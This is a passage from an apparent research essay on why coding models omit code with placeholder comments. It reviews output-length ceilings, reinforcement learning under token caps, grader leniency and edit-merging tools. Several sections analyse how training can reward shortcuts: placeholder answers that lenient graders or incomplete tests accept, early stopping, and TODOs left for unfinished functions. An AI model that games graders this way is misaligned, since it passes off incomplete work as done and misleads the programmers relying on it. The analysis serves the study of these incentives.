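With the last of these mixtures, the chatbot version of GLM-4-9B scored 77.4, almost as high as the 78.6 of the model from *LongWriter*, with less than 4% of the training. The chatbot could probably already write at length and learned from the examples when to do so, since a few hundred examples can hardly teach a model how to write.

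If that is right, a company could get longer answers with little effort, and two models with the same serving cap might differ in answer length because of a few hundred fine-tuning examples that nobody outside the company has seen.

### Inheriting a ceiling from another model

Many developers train their models to imitate answers collected from a stronger model instead of paying people to write examples. If the stronger model never writes more than 2,000 words, none of the examples will be longer than that, and the new model is likely to learn about the same limit. *LongWriter* suggests this as one reason so many models from different companies stopped at around the same length.

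The suggestion is plausible, and there is some direct evidence that a model can learn output length from another model. In *$\pi^2$* (2026), a paper on reasoning over long documents, a small model learned from the outputs of a larger one. The distribution of its output lengths, including its reasoning, became "remarkably similar" to the larger model's. That model learned to write more, but the same process should also be able to teach a model to write less.

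A model can exceed its inherited length limit if developers assemble long answers from shorter pieces, as the paragraph-by-paragraph method did with GPT-4o. Quan and colleagues did this without a stronger model. They started with two copies of the same chatbot, one to write answers and one to expand them. The second copy first expanded the opening half of an answer to about the length of the whole original. It then expanded the full answer, starting from most of the new opening as a guide to how much detail to include. The result was about twice as long as the original.

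Quan and colleagues trained both copies on these longer answers and repeated the process. After three rounds, the average answer had grown from about 1,000 words to about 8,000, with only a slight loss of quality. Alibaba used the method in its Qwen2.5 models. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.4 for length before any extra training, compared with 48.9 for Qwen2-7B, though other changes between the two generations may have contributed to the difference.

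### Later evidence

The ceiling also appears in models that work with images. In *LongWriter-V*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that such models struggled to write more than 1,000 coherent words, and traced this mainly to a lack of long examples in fine-tuning. To address this, they built a dataset of 22,158 examples with answers of up to 10,000 words.

Among text models, *WritingBench* (2025) found that most still stopped at around 3,000 tokens, and *LIFEBench* (2025) found that many fell well short of their advertised maximum. The training data may not have changed much, since *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations* (2026) reports that most standard fine-tuning datasets still consist mainly of examples under 4,000 tokens.

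Besides training on example answers, reinforcement learning can also raise a model's length limit. In *LongWriter-Zero*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) used it with a score based partly on the length of each attempt. An answer within the expected range got the full length score, and a shorter one got its length divided by the bottom of the range. If the minimum was 2,700 words, a 1,350-word answer got half the full length score. The model could write up to 14,000 tokens per attempt.

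The model learned to write at length without long examples to imitate. In head-to-head comparisons of writing, it reached a chess-style rating of 1,221, while the same starting model reached 964 after fine-tuning on data that included the 6,000 long examples. These ratings reflect quality as well as length, so they don't show how far each method raised the limit on output length.

Fine-tuning doesn't always limit a model's output to the length of its training examples. In *Hermes 4 Technical Report*, Teknium, Jin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on examples of at most 16,000 tokens. On a set of coding problems, the model was still reasoning when it filled its 40,960-token context window in 60% of cases. Two larger Hermes models, which they built from a different model family, didn't need correcting for overlong reasoning, so the starting model may be part of the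 reason.

Their solution is the best evidence that fine-tuning can teach a length limit directly. They took the model's own reasoning, inserted an end-of-reasoning marker at 30,000 tokens, and trained the model only on that marker and the end token. The researchers say the model learned "after N tokens, stop". Afterwards, it ran out of tokens on 0.1% of the coding problems, and its score rose from 28.6 to 42.5, presumably because it reached an answer more often.

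### Does any of this apply to code?

The Hermes result involves coding problems, but the limit applied to the reasoning, not the program that followed. *Z1* (2025) trained a model on reasoning about code and found that choosing the longest examples made the model reason for longer. Neither study tested whether training on short programs makes a model write short programs.

Fine-tuning on one kind of task can change the length of a model's answers on another. In *Writing-RL* (2025), fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on writing examples more than quadrupled the average length of its answers to questions about long documents, from 185 to 790, while its score on those questions fell slightly. A model fine-tuned on short chat answers might therefore write short programs too. This doesn't always happen, though. The long examples in *LongWriter* didn't lengthen answers to requests for short texts.

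He, Yang and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing this on code in *On Stable Long-Form Generation*. They asked models for outputs in many numbered sections, including stories and libraries of Python functions. No model completed a request for more than 50 sections. Some stopped early with a polite closing remark, and others wrote the first few sections and then skipped to the last.

On a 100-section task, one of the *LongWriter* models wrote the most, at 6,320 words, but its output was very repetitive and it scored only 32.6% for accuracy on the Python functions. The ordinary chatbot version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote 350 words but scored 92.4%. Training on long prose examples had made the *LongWriter* model write more without making it good at long code.

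He and colleagues got much better results without any training. They blocked the end token until the final section and, once a section was long enough, pushed the model towards the next section's title. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's average output from 445 words to 15,651, against a target of 20,000. So early stopping again accounted for much of the shortfall, but the pushes between sections must have helped too. He and colleagues mention short training data as only one possible cause of early stopping. They mostly studied attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text, and found that attention to the instructions often collapsed or became erratic before a failure.

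These experiments measured how much the models wrote, and the failures they describe are early endings, repetition and missing sections. None of them counted placeholder comments, so they support a learned length ceiling but don't explain the comments. There is also no public record of how long the code examples in GPT-4 Turbo's fine-tuning data were, or of what OpenAI did with the ones that were too long.

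## How does reinforcement learning under a length limit teach budgeting?

Unlike supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning can limit the length of a model's answers without showing it short examples, because the model learns from its own attempts. Almost all the experiments on this involve mathematical reasoning, so the effects on code have to be inferred.

Training a model to use fewer tokens has a very different effect from capping its output when it is served. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) capped an ordinary Qwen3-4B model at 2,048 tokens on four reasoning tests. The model hit the cap on 93.3% of the problems, and its average accuracy was 30.5 points lower than with a cap of about 8,000. Versions of the same model trained to use fewer tokens wrote about 2,000 on average and scored within 1.4 points of the ordinary model's accuracy under the larger cap.

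### One training step

In each training step, the model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and any that the training cap cuts off usually score zero or get a penalty. In a common method called GRPO, training compares each attempt with the others in its group:

advantage = (score − group's mean score) / group's standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

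Suppose the task is to return a 380-line file in full with one function corrected, and the training cap is 4,096 tokens. The model makes ten attempts, and one of them uses placeholders:

| Attempt | Number | Score | Score minus the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rewrite, accepted | 5 | 1 | +0.4 |
| Full rewrite, rejected | 1 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Full rewrite, cut off at the cap | 3 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Short answer with placeholders, accepted | 1 | 1 | +0.4 |

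The mean score is 0.6. The nine full rewrites average 0.04 below it, and the answer with placeholders is 0.4 above it. Dividing by the standard deviation, 0.49, changes the size of these differences but not their signs. So this step makes placeholders more likely and full rewrites slightly less likely, even though five of the six rewrites that finished were good.

The model only has to learn that answers with placeholders tend to score better for files like this one. It never receives the cap as input, and it doesn't have to estimate how long its answer will be. But reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that already appears in some attempts, so if none of the ten had contained a placeholder, this step could not have encouraged them.

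### When do placeholders pay?

Over many steps, the average scores of the two kinds of answer decide which one wins. Let *F* be the share of full rewrites that finish within the cap, *a* the share of finished rewrites that the grader accepts, and *g* the share of answers with placeholders that it accepts. Assume that an accepted answer scores 1, that anything else scores 0, and that the answers with placeholders always fit. A full rewrite then scores *F* × *a* on average and an answer with placeholders scores *g*, so placeholders pay when

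*g* > *F* × *a*

Suppose full rewrites of the 380-line file average 3,800 tokens, with a standard deviation of 600. The 4,096-token cap is 0.49 standard deviations above the average, so about 69% of the rewrites finish. If the grader accepts 90% of those, the expected score is 0.69 × 0.9 = 0.62. A 900-token answer with placeholders scores higher on average if the grader accepts it more than 62% of the time.

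With a training cap of 16,384 tokens, practically every rewrite finishes, and the threshold rises to 90%. With the lower cap, it depends heavily on the length of the file (again assuming a standard deviation of 600):

| Average full rewrite | Share finishing within 4,096 tokens | Acceptance rate above which placeholders pay |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 tokens | 97% | 87% |
| 3,800 tokens | 69% | 62% |
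| 4,500 tokens | 25% | 23% |
| 6,000 tokens | 0.08% | 0.07% |

For the 600-line file, which takes 6,000 tokens, a grader that accepts one placeholder answer in a thousand is lenient enough for training to favor placeholders. Each success also has more effect on training because successes are rare. If 15 full rewrites are cut off and one answer with placeholders passes, that answer's advantage is 3.9, compared with 0.8 in the group of ten above.

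If all 16 attempts are cut off, every score equals the mean, so the model learns nothing about which attempts were better. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls this "reward starvation". A low cap on long files could therefore have no effect for a long time, then a large effect as soon as a shortcut succeeds.

The threshold also depends on whether a cut-off attempt scores worse than a rejected one. If rejection scores 0 and reaching the cap scores −1, the 3,800-token rewrite's expected score drops from 0.62 to 0.62 − 0.31 = 0.31, so placeholders need only half the previous acceptance rate to score higher on average. *REBEL* (2024) used such a penalty when training chatbots with a reward model, a grader trained to predict which answers people will prefer. Any answer that exceeded the maximum length got a fixed score of −4 instead of the reward model's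 score.

A model can also save tokens by cutting explanation instead of code. If the average rewrite opens with 300 tokens of explanation, dropping them raises the share of rewrites that finish to 84% and the threshold to 76%. A model may well learn this first, since it doesn't make the answer less correct. But the model can't shorten the file itself if the answer has to include all of it. A chain of mathematical reasoning usually has more that can be cut, such as repeated checks, which is an important difference between the experiments and the code example.

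### How do graders treat missing code?

Test suites catch most placeholders, but they can miss one if no test depends on the missing code. Python ignores the comment "rest of the file unchanged", so the shop program's discount function would still run, and the program would fail only when something called the missing refund function. If the developer tested only the discount calculation, the shortened file would pass every test.

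Human and model graders usually read the answer without running it, so they may accept a placeholder that clearly stands for code the programmer already has. There seems to be no published experiment on how often this happens. A simple one would replace the unchanged functions in a set of correct files with comments and count how many files a grader still accepts.

The instructions researchers give to model graders offer some indirect evidence. In *Socratic Students* (2025), a model scores how far along a student's code is towards a correct solution. Code that has part of the structure but lacks the core logic gets 0.25. Code with the right main idea but important parts missing or wrong gets 0.5, and mostly correct code with minor mistakes gets 0.75.

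The same calculation works with these partial scores. A placeholder answer that earned 0.5 would lose to full rewrites averaging 3,800 tokens, which score at least 0.62, but it could beat those averaging 4,500, which score about 0.23. (A grader this generous might also give something to a rejected rewrite, which would raise both thresholds a little. If it also gave partial credit to files that had been cut off, much of the pressure would disappear.)

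The grader in *Rubric Is All You Need* (2025) has even more forgiving instructions. It marks university students' Java programs one point of the marking scheme at a time, and is told to ignore syntax errors and "infer the student's logical flow and intention from the code". A comment such as "write one row per order" makes the intention very clear, but the grader might not give marks for it because the prompt also calls for logical correctness.

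Some marking schemes also count unnecessary code as a fault. *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course* (2026) distinguishes answers that contain only the required code from those with redundant functions, test cases or long explanations. That is reasonable for homework, but a grader that applied a similar standard might penalize 370 lines of copied code as unnecessary. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) discusses "agreeableness bias" in model graders that check feedback for programming students. If that bias extended to incomplete code, graders would be even more likely to accept placeholders.

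These graders mostly mark students' work, and the developers of a commercial model may use much stricter ones. *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes model graders that the Chinese company Moonshot AI built for coding agents. They supplement automatic checks, so an answer can't rely on the graders' scores alone. Their criteria include strict instruction following, which should count against a placeholder when the user asked for the full file, and an "appropriate level of detail", which could count for or against one.

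### Masking and graduated penalties

A developer can change what happens to an attempt that reaches the cap. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a reinforcement-learning system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, tests two alternatives to the usual flat penalty. The researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B on competition mathematics, with 16 attempts per problem. They argue that a flat penalty gives the model a misleading signal, because it can punish sound reasoning just for being long.

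Their first alternative is masking, where training ignores the tokens of a cut-off attempt, so the attempt makes no output more or less likely. Suppose the developer also leaves the three cut-off rewrites out of the mean for the group of ten. Six of the remaining seven attempts score 1, so the mean is 0.86, and the answer with placeholders is only 0.14 above it instead of 0.4.

Over many steps, full rewrites are then scored only on the attempts that finish. Those attempts average 0.9, so the threshold for placeholders returns to 90%, as if there were no cap. If the developer masks the cut-off attempts but still counts their zeros in the mean, some of the pressure remains, because the lower mean makes every finished answer look better than it should.

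Masking helps little with the 600-line file. Nearly all full rewrites reach the cap, so they earn neither a penalty nor a reward, and the model learns almost entirely from whatever short answers it happens to produce.

DAPO's second alternative is a graduated penalty, which starts before the cap:

| Length of the attempt, *L* | Amount added to the score |
|---|---|
| *L* ≤ *L*max − *L*cache | 0 |
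| *L*max − *L*cache < *L* ≤ *L*max | ((*L*max − *L*cache) − *L*) / *L*cache |
| *L* > *L*max | −1 |

Here *L*max is the cap and *L*cache is the width of the zone in which the penalty grows. The researchers set them to 20,480 and 4,096 tokens, so the penalty begins at 16,384. An attempt of 18,432 tokens is halfway through the zone and loses 0.5. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1, so a correct answer of that length ends up with 0.5.

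Both changes seemed to help. Masking raised the basic method's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, from 30% to 36%. Another change brought the score to 38%, and adding the graduated penalty then raised it to 41%.

But they have opposite effects on the incentive to use placeholders. Suppose a developer applied the graduated penalty to the 380-line file, with a cap of 4,096 tokens and a penalty zone in the same proportion, starting at about 3,277. The average 3,800-token rewrite would be well inside the zone. Full rewrites would lose 0.57 on average, so placeholders would earn more reward than full rewrites if the grader accepted at least about a third of them, compared with 62% under the flat penalty. The graduated penalty gives the model a clearer signal about length, but in this case it encourages the model to write less.

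### Why do answers settle below the cap?

A model trained under a cap can end up writing far less than the cap allows. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a small version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics problems with a 4,000-token cap, and gave any attempt that exceeded it a score of zero. In one run, answers settled at around 2,000 tokens.

The researchers blame the mix of problems. At the start of training, all 16 attempts scored zero on nearly half of the problems, mainly because the attempts were too long. Later, all 16 attempts were correct on almost 40% of the problems. These were typically easy, with short solutions, and the researchers think the model adapted too closely to them.

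That explanation is probably incomplete. If all 16 attempts at a problem score 1, each score equals the mean and each attempt has an advantage of zero, so the easiest problems can't directly push the model towards shorter answers. The pressure seems more likely to come from problems with mixed results, where the attempts that finish in time tend to be the short ones.

Their fix worked. They discarded every problem on which all the attempts scored the same and drew new ones until the batch was full, as DAPO also does. The model then cut its answers sharply, but later lengthened them until it was using most of the 4,000 tokens. Together with two other changes to the training method, the filtering shortened the original model's answers by over 70% with no loss of accuracy.

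Answers vary in length, so a developer should expect the average to fall somewhat below the cap. If the standard deviation is 600 tokens, the average has to be about 2,700 tokens, or 270 lines at 10 tokens a line, for 99% of answers to fit within 4,096. A training cap of 4,096 tokens could therefore discourage full rewrites of files that would usually have fitted.

### Rewards for staying within a budget

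Some researchers cut a model off at a cap and also reward it for staying within a token budget. Their results show that a model can easily satisfy a limit in an unhelpful way.

Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, first tried asking DeepSeek-R1 to solve AIME problems by thinking for a stated number of tokens, from 1,000 to 32,000, and to "take the budget very seriously". It thought for about 8,000 tokens regardless. Raising the budget from 2,000 to 32,000 lengthened its reasoning by only 5%. This isn't very surprising, because DeepSeek had rewarded it for correct answers in the right format and not for keeping to a budget.

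The researchers then trained a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, on an arithmetic game. The player gets a few numbers and has to combine them to reach a target, such as making 18 from 73, 91 and 36. They compared two ways of adding a length reward to the usual score:

| When the model earned the length reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Whenever the response was shorter than the budget | Very short, unhelpful responses |
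| Only when it was within 100 tokens of the budget | Responses that followed the budget, with higher accuracy at higher budgets |

In the first version, the model could earn the length reward without solving anything. In the second, it had to use the tokens, and in one response it even checked that its reasoning had stayed within 300 tokens. But it was still less accurate than a model trained without a length reward. An ordinary training cap differs from the first version in that a short answer earns no reward if the grader rejects it, but a lenient grader would make the two more alike.

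Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, found a way to avoid most of this problem. The model has a budget for its average answer, *B*, and each answer is scored as

score = task score − *λ* × max((*L* − *B*)/*B*, 0)

The second term penalizes the model for tokens over the budget but doesn't reward it for being under. The weight *λ* rises when the average answer in a batch exceeds the budget and falls when it doesn't. The researchers also tried a version without the "max", in which every token saved raised the score, even in answers that were already short. Early in training, that model's answers became extremely short and useless, and its task score fell sharply. It recovered later, but ended up with slightly lower accuracy and longer answers than the model trained with the "max".

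They also limit *λ* so that short wrong answers don't outscore long correct ones. Suppose the budget is 2,000 tokens and a correct answer takes 4,000, which is 100% over. If *λ* were 2, the correct answer would score 1 − 2 = −1, while a short wrong answer would score 0. Keeping *λ* below 1 prevents this. The file example has the same trade-off, since a good but long rewrite can lose to an incomplete file.

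With these safeguards, a 1.5-billion-parameter model could save a lot of tokens at little cost. These are its averages on four mathematics tests:

| Budget in training | Tokens per answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 5,176 | 51.1% |
| 2,000 | 2,462 | 50.3% |
| 1,750 | 2,410 | 49.1% |
| 1,500 | 2,119 | 48.3% |
| 1,000 | 1,643 | 47.1% |

The paper leaves code to future work. A model can probably remove half of a long chain of reasoning without losing much, but removing half of a file would leave out code the program needs.

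A budget penalty can also reward a model for giving up. Xia, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning*, trained one model to guide another's reasoning and decide when it should stop. They warn that simply adding a penalty for exceeding the budget creates a "perverse incentive" for a model to stop early on questions it hasn't yet solved. They give this as a reason for their design, not as a measured result.

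Suppose a model is stuck with 60% of its budget left. If it continues, it has a 20% chance of solving the problem, but it will finish 60% over budget and lose 0.3. Its expected score is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. If it stops now with a wrong answer, it gets 0, so stopping is better. To fix this, Xia and colleagues also penalise wrong answers for unused budget. With the same penalty weight, stopping now would score −0.3, which is worse than the −0.1 expected from continuing.

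In code, the equivalent would be leaving the export function as a "TODO" because writing it properly might take too long. The same correction would work only if the grader marked the "TODO" as a failure.

*BudgetThinker* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares its training method with ThinkPrune, an earlier way of teaching a model to reason briefly, and finds that the model trained with ThinkPrune often stopped too soon and left much of its budget unused. BudgetThinker states the budget in the prompt and inserts markers into the text as the model uses it up. Its length reward penalizes overshooting more steeply than undershooting, so exceeding the budget by a quarter brings the same penalty as writing nothing.

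They also tightened the budget in stages, from 6,000 tokens to 4,000, 3,000 and finally 2,000. On a set of mathematics problems, the share of the model's answers that finished within 2,000 tokens rose from 47% after the first stage to 87% after the last, and its accuracy at that budget rose from 79.6% to 83.6%. So training with smaller budgets can teach a model to fit its answers into less space, and on these problems it didn't have to leave out anything important.

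### Does a shared cap make a model ration its tokens?

In most of these experiments, the model works on one problem per attempt. A request for code often has several parts, such as correcting one function and adding another, and tokens used on one part leave fewer for the others.

Yang and colleagues studied this kind of competition in mathematics by putting three problems into one prompt and giving the model 8,000 tokens for all three answers. Each attempt earned credit for the share of problems it got right, so it kept any credit for the first two answers even if the third was cut off. There was no penalty for length, but a model that used too many tokens on the first problem might have no room for the last.

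That was enough to make an 8-billion-parameter model write less. Between the first 50 and the last 50 of 1,000 training steps, its average attempt shrank from 6,867 tokens to 5,034, while its score for correct answers rose from 0.14 to 0.51. The cap stayed the same, so the change came from what the model learned.

Under this arrangement, more reasoning on the first problem is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a correct answer there by more than it lowers the chances on the others. In the shop program, copying out the refund function uses about as many tokens as writing a new function of the same length, but a grader that gives credit for each requested change would reward only the new one. Under a tight cap, skipping the copy makes room for the rest with the least loss of credit. A model could learn to skip the copy even from a test suite, if the tests checked each change separately and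 never called the refund function.

### Does the habit outlast the limit?

A model that has learned to budget should keep its answers short even when a higher serving cap gives it more room. Several of these experiments tested this, at least in mathematics. The models in *LACONIC* had a cap of about 4,000 tokens during training and 32,000 during testing. The model trained with a budget of 2,000 tokens averaged 2,462 in the tests, less than half of the original model's 5,176.

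The models trained on three problems at a time also wrote less when later given a single problem. The 8-billion-parameter model's average answer fell from 13,042 tokens to 9,891, and a smaller model's fell from 15,336 to 11,914. Both became slightly more accurate.

These models seem to have learned to reason more economically, while still using more tokens on difficult problems. They hadn't learned a fixed ceiling, since their average answers in the tests were longer than the 8,000 tokens they had in training for all three problems together. In *LACONIC*, the model with the 2,000-token budget still averaged 3,976 tokens on AIME problems, the hardest in the set, and 1,556 on an easier test.

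Moonshot is more pessimistic about rigid budgets. The *Kimi K2.5* report describes "length-overfitting", in which models trained under strict budgets often fail to use extra tokens when given them, and fall back on truncated reasoning even for complex problems. The report gives no figures for this. These accounts may differ because a shared or average budget, unlike a rigid one, lets a model use more tokens on a hard problem.

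Moonshot's solution, Toggle, alternates between two training phases. In one, a correct answer scores only if it fits the problem's budget, which is based on the lengths of the model's own correct answers. This rule applies only to problems the model already solves reliably. In the other phase, the model can write up to the maximum length without a penalty. In tests on an earlier Kimi model, Toggle reduced output by 25–30% with almost no loss of performance.

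For code, this would mean enforcing a budget only on files that the model can reliably return in full. But if the grader counted placeholders as complete, the budget would be based partly on the lengths of shortened files, and full rewrites would start to count as too long.

### What about commercial models?

At least one company, Moonshot, has trained a general-purpose model in roughly the way the file example assumes. For Kimi K2, the predecessor of K2.5, it set a maximum number of tokens per response for each type of task. It cut off and penalized responses that went over, so that the model would learn to finish within the limit. Reinforcement learning tends to make answers longer, and Moonshot had concluded that the extra length often wasn't justified outside reasoning tasks. It reports that the limit made the model's answers more concise and still effective.

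Kimi K2 is also a strong coding model, so it provides better evidence about placeholder code than a small model playing an arithmetic game. But an answer can be shorter because it explains less or because it leaves out part of the file, and an overall gain in efficiency doesn't distinguish between the two. Counting placeholders in K2's answers before and after this stage of training would show whether it had started leaving out more code.

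The experiments date mostly from 2025 and 2026, and none used GPT-4 Turbo, the subject of many early complaints about laziness. *REBEL* shows that researchers were already penalising overlong answers in chatbot training by April 2024, using a reward model that didn't run code. That combination is the most likely to encourage placeholders, but the paper isn't evidence of what OpenAI did.

OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from late 2024, also provides little evidence. Marjanović and colleagues note that OpenAI published neither the model's chains of reasoning nor its training recipe, and *DAPO* makes a similar complaint. A training cap of around 4,000 tokens could explain why a model avoids writing long files, but so could an explicit length penalty, such as the one in *Kimi k1.5 Technical Report* (2025), or a grader that preferred short answers.

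## Why would a shortened answer contain a placeholder?

A model that has learned to write less can do so in several ways. Suppose a programmer wants the 600-line shop file back with the discount function corrected, and something in the model's training makes a 6,000-token answer unlikely. Each of these answers would fit under a 4,096-token cap:

| Short answer | What the programmer has to do next |
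|---|---|
| The corrected function, then nothing | Work out whether the rest should stay |
| A description of the correction | Write the code |
| A diff or a search-and-replace block | Apply it, by hand or with a tool |
| The file with several functions silently missing | Notice, then restore them |
| The corrected function and "rest of the file unchanged" | Paste the rest back |

A length limit doesn't explain why a model would shorten an answer with a placeholder rather than in another way. Whatever does explain it could have the same effect without a limit.

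### Habits learned from people

People often leave code out when they explain a change. A tutorial that changes one line of a program usually shows that line, a few lines around it and three dots. Forum answers do the same, and few code reviewers would write out 600 lines to correct one of them. Language models train on a lot of this text, so even without an output-token cap, it is ordinary for a model to write "rest of the code here" after a corrected function.

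Programming languages also encourage placeholders. In Python, three dots are valid code, and files that only list a library's functions use them in place of every function body. A Python function can't consist of a comment alone, so programmers who put off writing the body often add `pass`, which does nothing. A model can learn from such examples how to leave a function unwritten in a program that still runs.

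Some researchers guard against placeholders even when the answer is short. *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs* (2025) had models solve Python exercises while playing characters such as a "tired" data analyst or an "expert" professor. The prompt bans "TODO" comments, "not implemented" errors and functions containing only `pass`. Each exercise asks for only a named function, so an output cap should hardly matter. The researchers evidently thought the ban was worth including, but it doesn't show how often models wrote placeholders.

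Unchanged code also gives the reader very little information. A programmer who has just pasted a file into a chat already has it, and 590 repeated lines make the ten new ones harder to find. Continue's *Instant Apply*, an article from the makers of a coding assistant, calls placeholders "a nice UI in chat" for this reason, but adds that programmers who have to copy and paste the answer need the whole file. Whether a placeholder helps or harms therefore depends on how the answer will be used, and the model may have no information about that. This factor can also produce placeholders without a cap, but only for unchanged code. It doesn't explain a placeholder for the new export function, which appears nowhere else in the conversation.

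A placeholder also rarely breaks the file. In *LLMigrate*, Liu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may leave code out because the result is more likely to pass the Rust compiler's strict checks. Their tool may also have favored short answers, since it repeated each translation until a syntax checker accepted it.

To see how, suppose that 20% of a model's translations leave something out. The checker rejects 60% of the complete translations, which have more room for errors, but only 10% of the incomplete ones. Of every 100 attempts, it accepts 32 complete translations and 18 incomplete ones, so 36% of the accepted translations have gaps. The checker has nearly doubled the share of incomplete code without any limit on length. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

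### Tools that ask for placeholders

Some coding tools have made the placeholder part of their edit format. Morph's *Fast Apply* documents one such system, which the company Morph sells to developers of coding agents. The agent writes only the changed lines and puts a comment wherever it skips something. A second model reads the original file and the edit, then writes out the complete file. In Python, the correction to the shop file might look like this:

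```python
# ... existing code ...
def apply_discount(order, rate):
    order.total = order.total * (1 - rate)
    return order
# ... existing code ...
```

Morph instructs agents to mark every unchanged section with a placeholder, because omitting the marker "will cause deletions". To delete a function, the agent shows the code on either side and leaves the function out without a placeholder. In another tool description, Morph tells the agent that "a less intelligent model" will read the edit, and asks it to write as little unchanged code as possible.

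The reasons for doing this are cost and speed. Morph estimates that rewriting a 500-line file takes an agent eight seconds and costs about $0.12, and that its format uses 40% fewer tokens than full rewrites. Output caps aren't the reason, since one of Morph's code samples sets `max_tokens` to 12,000 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, enough to write the 600-line file twice.

The merging model does have to write the whole file, and Morph's merging models stop at 16,000 tokens. But according to Relace's *Apply Code*, a rival company's merging model can write 128,000, so the practice doesn't depend on such a low limit. Restoring the unchanged code also seems much easier than writing the edit, since Osmosis offers a model for the job with only 1.7 billion parameters.

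Continue found a way to merge edits without a second model. Its system prompt asks for placeholders in a fixed form, and ordinary software then compares the structure of the two versions. In Continue's example, the original file contains imports, a type definition, a style and a function that draws a checkbox. The model is adding a green tick, so it writes the imports, a placeholder, a new style for the tick and a revised checkbox function. The software goes through the original in order:

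1. The imports match, so they stay as they are.
2. The type definition has no match, but the next item in the answer is the placeholder, so the software keeps the definition.
3. The old style has no match either, so the placeholder covers that too.
4. The checkbox function matches its revised version, which replaces it. The new style came just before it in the answer, so it goes into the file there.

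The result is a complete file, which the programmer can compare with the original before accepting it.

Other tools generate the whole file and don't necessarily require markers. Microsoft's *Smarter AI Edits in Visual Studio Copilot* (2025) describes an early system that used text-matching rules to work out where a suggestion belonged and succeeded about half the time. Microsoft replaced it with a model that writes an "ideal" version of the file with the suggestion in place. Software then compares that version with the real file to find the edits.

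Tools like these may also have strengthened the habit. If a company trains a model on sessions from a tool that merges edits, the model might use the same format in an ordinary chat, where nothing will fill the gaps. This is speculation, though Continue says that many models "appear to have been trained" to write placeholder comments predictably. The tools probably didn't start the habit, since OpenAI had already released a version of GPT-4 Turbo meant to reduce "laziness" when Cursor, a popular code editor, announced its own model for fast full-file edits in May 2024.

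Models also differ in how they shorten an edit. Morph warns developers that OpenAI's models, when set to reason at length, often write a patch (a kind of diff). Developers who prefer placeholders can ask for them in the system prompt. So the choice between a diff and a placeholder seems to depend on the model's training and instructions, even when both would save about the same number of tokens.

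### Unchanged code and new code

A placeholder for unchanged code can be a good edit if it is clear where the skipped code belongs and that code needs no change. If the programmer explicitly asked for the complete file, the answer does not meet the request, even though no new code is missing.

A placeholder for code that was never written leaves the work unfinished, and no merging tool can supply the missing code. Morph advises developers not to use its format for new files because "there's nothing to merge".

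A cap also explains why a model would skip copying old code much better than it explains why a model would skip writing new code. Suppose the export function takes 15 lines, or 150 tokens. The complete answer is then 6,150 tokens, which is 2,054 over a 4,096-token cap. Replacing the new function with a 20-token "TODO" saves only 130 tokens, so the answer is still 1,924 over. Replacing about 210 lines of old code with a short comment brings the answer under the cap. A model trying to fit the cap would therefore have good reason to skip the old code and almost none to skip the new function.

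This argument doesn't work for a program written from scratch. If all 600 lines are new, a model short of room has to leave something unwritten or write a simpler program. But it may also skip a function because it is difficult to write. If length were the reason, the longest functions should be missing most often, rather than the hardest ones, some of which are short.

Code can also be left unwritten on purpose, for reasons unrelated to output caps. *A-JIT* (2026) proposes a programming system in which developers and agents can mark missing code as a "hole". The hole can record what the code should take in and return, the conditions it must satisfy and where to find examples. An agent can fill it later, even while the program is running. This is more useful than a bare "TODO" because the software can find every hole and look up what belongs there.

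### Signs of weak copying

Long files are also hard for models to copy accurately. To reproduce 600 lines, a model has to keep its place in the original. If two functions begin similarly, it might jump from the first to the second and omit everything in between.

A model that loses its place while copying should omit code without leaving a comment, because nothing about the error would prompt one. A placeholder is therefore unlikely to be this kind of copying error. But it doesn't prove budgeting either, since the habits and tools described above could produce the same comment. Silent omissions are even more ambiguous, because a model could also drop code silently to save space.

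There is good evidence that models struggle with long code in general. *Enhancing LLMs in Long Code Translation through Instrumentation and Program State Alignment* (2025) tested models on translating programs between languages. For CodeLlama-7B, a small coding model, the share of translations that passed their tests fell almost to zero once the input exceeded 1,024 tokens. More capable models lost half their performance as the input approached 4,096 tokens. The researchers attribute this to difficulty understanding long code and more mistakes in long outputs. They measured failures of every kind, so the results don't show how many translations had code missing.

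*Syzygy* (2024) reports that models translating C to Rust often skipped "some intermediate component" of a long function. A gap in the middle seems more likely to come from losing track of position in the function than from an attempt to finish early, though budgeting could also cause one.

### Deleted code in library migrations

Islam, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Using LLMs for Library Migration*, asked each of three models from 2024 to replace one Python library with another in real projects, such as swapping one tool for making web requests for a different one. This task involves a lot of copying. The 314 migrations required 2,910 code changes in total.

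The prompt asked for an explanation, then for "the modified code". It told the model not to refactor, reformat or change anything unrelated. The researchers ran every migration ten times with each model and evaluated one run at random:

| | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output limit in tokens | about 4,096 | 16,384 | 16,384 |
| Migrations with at least one file missing | 132 | 11 | 13 |
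| Required changes evaluated | 911 | 1,966 | 1,996 |
| Required changes where the model wrongly removed code | 9 | 15 | 10 |
| Required changes the model didn't attempt | 1 | 38 | 12 |

Llama's limit is an estimate, because its input and output had to share 8,192 tokens and the researchers assumed that each would take half. Token limits caused nearly all the missing files by preventing answers altogether.

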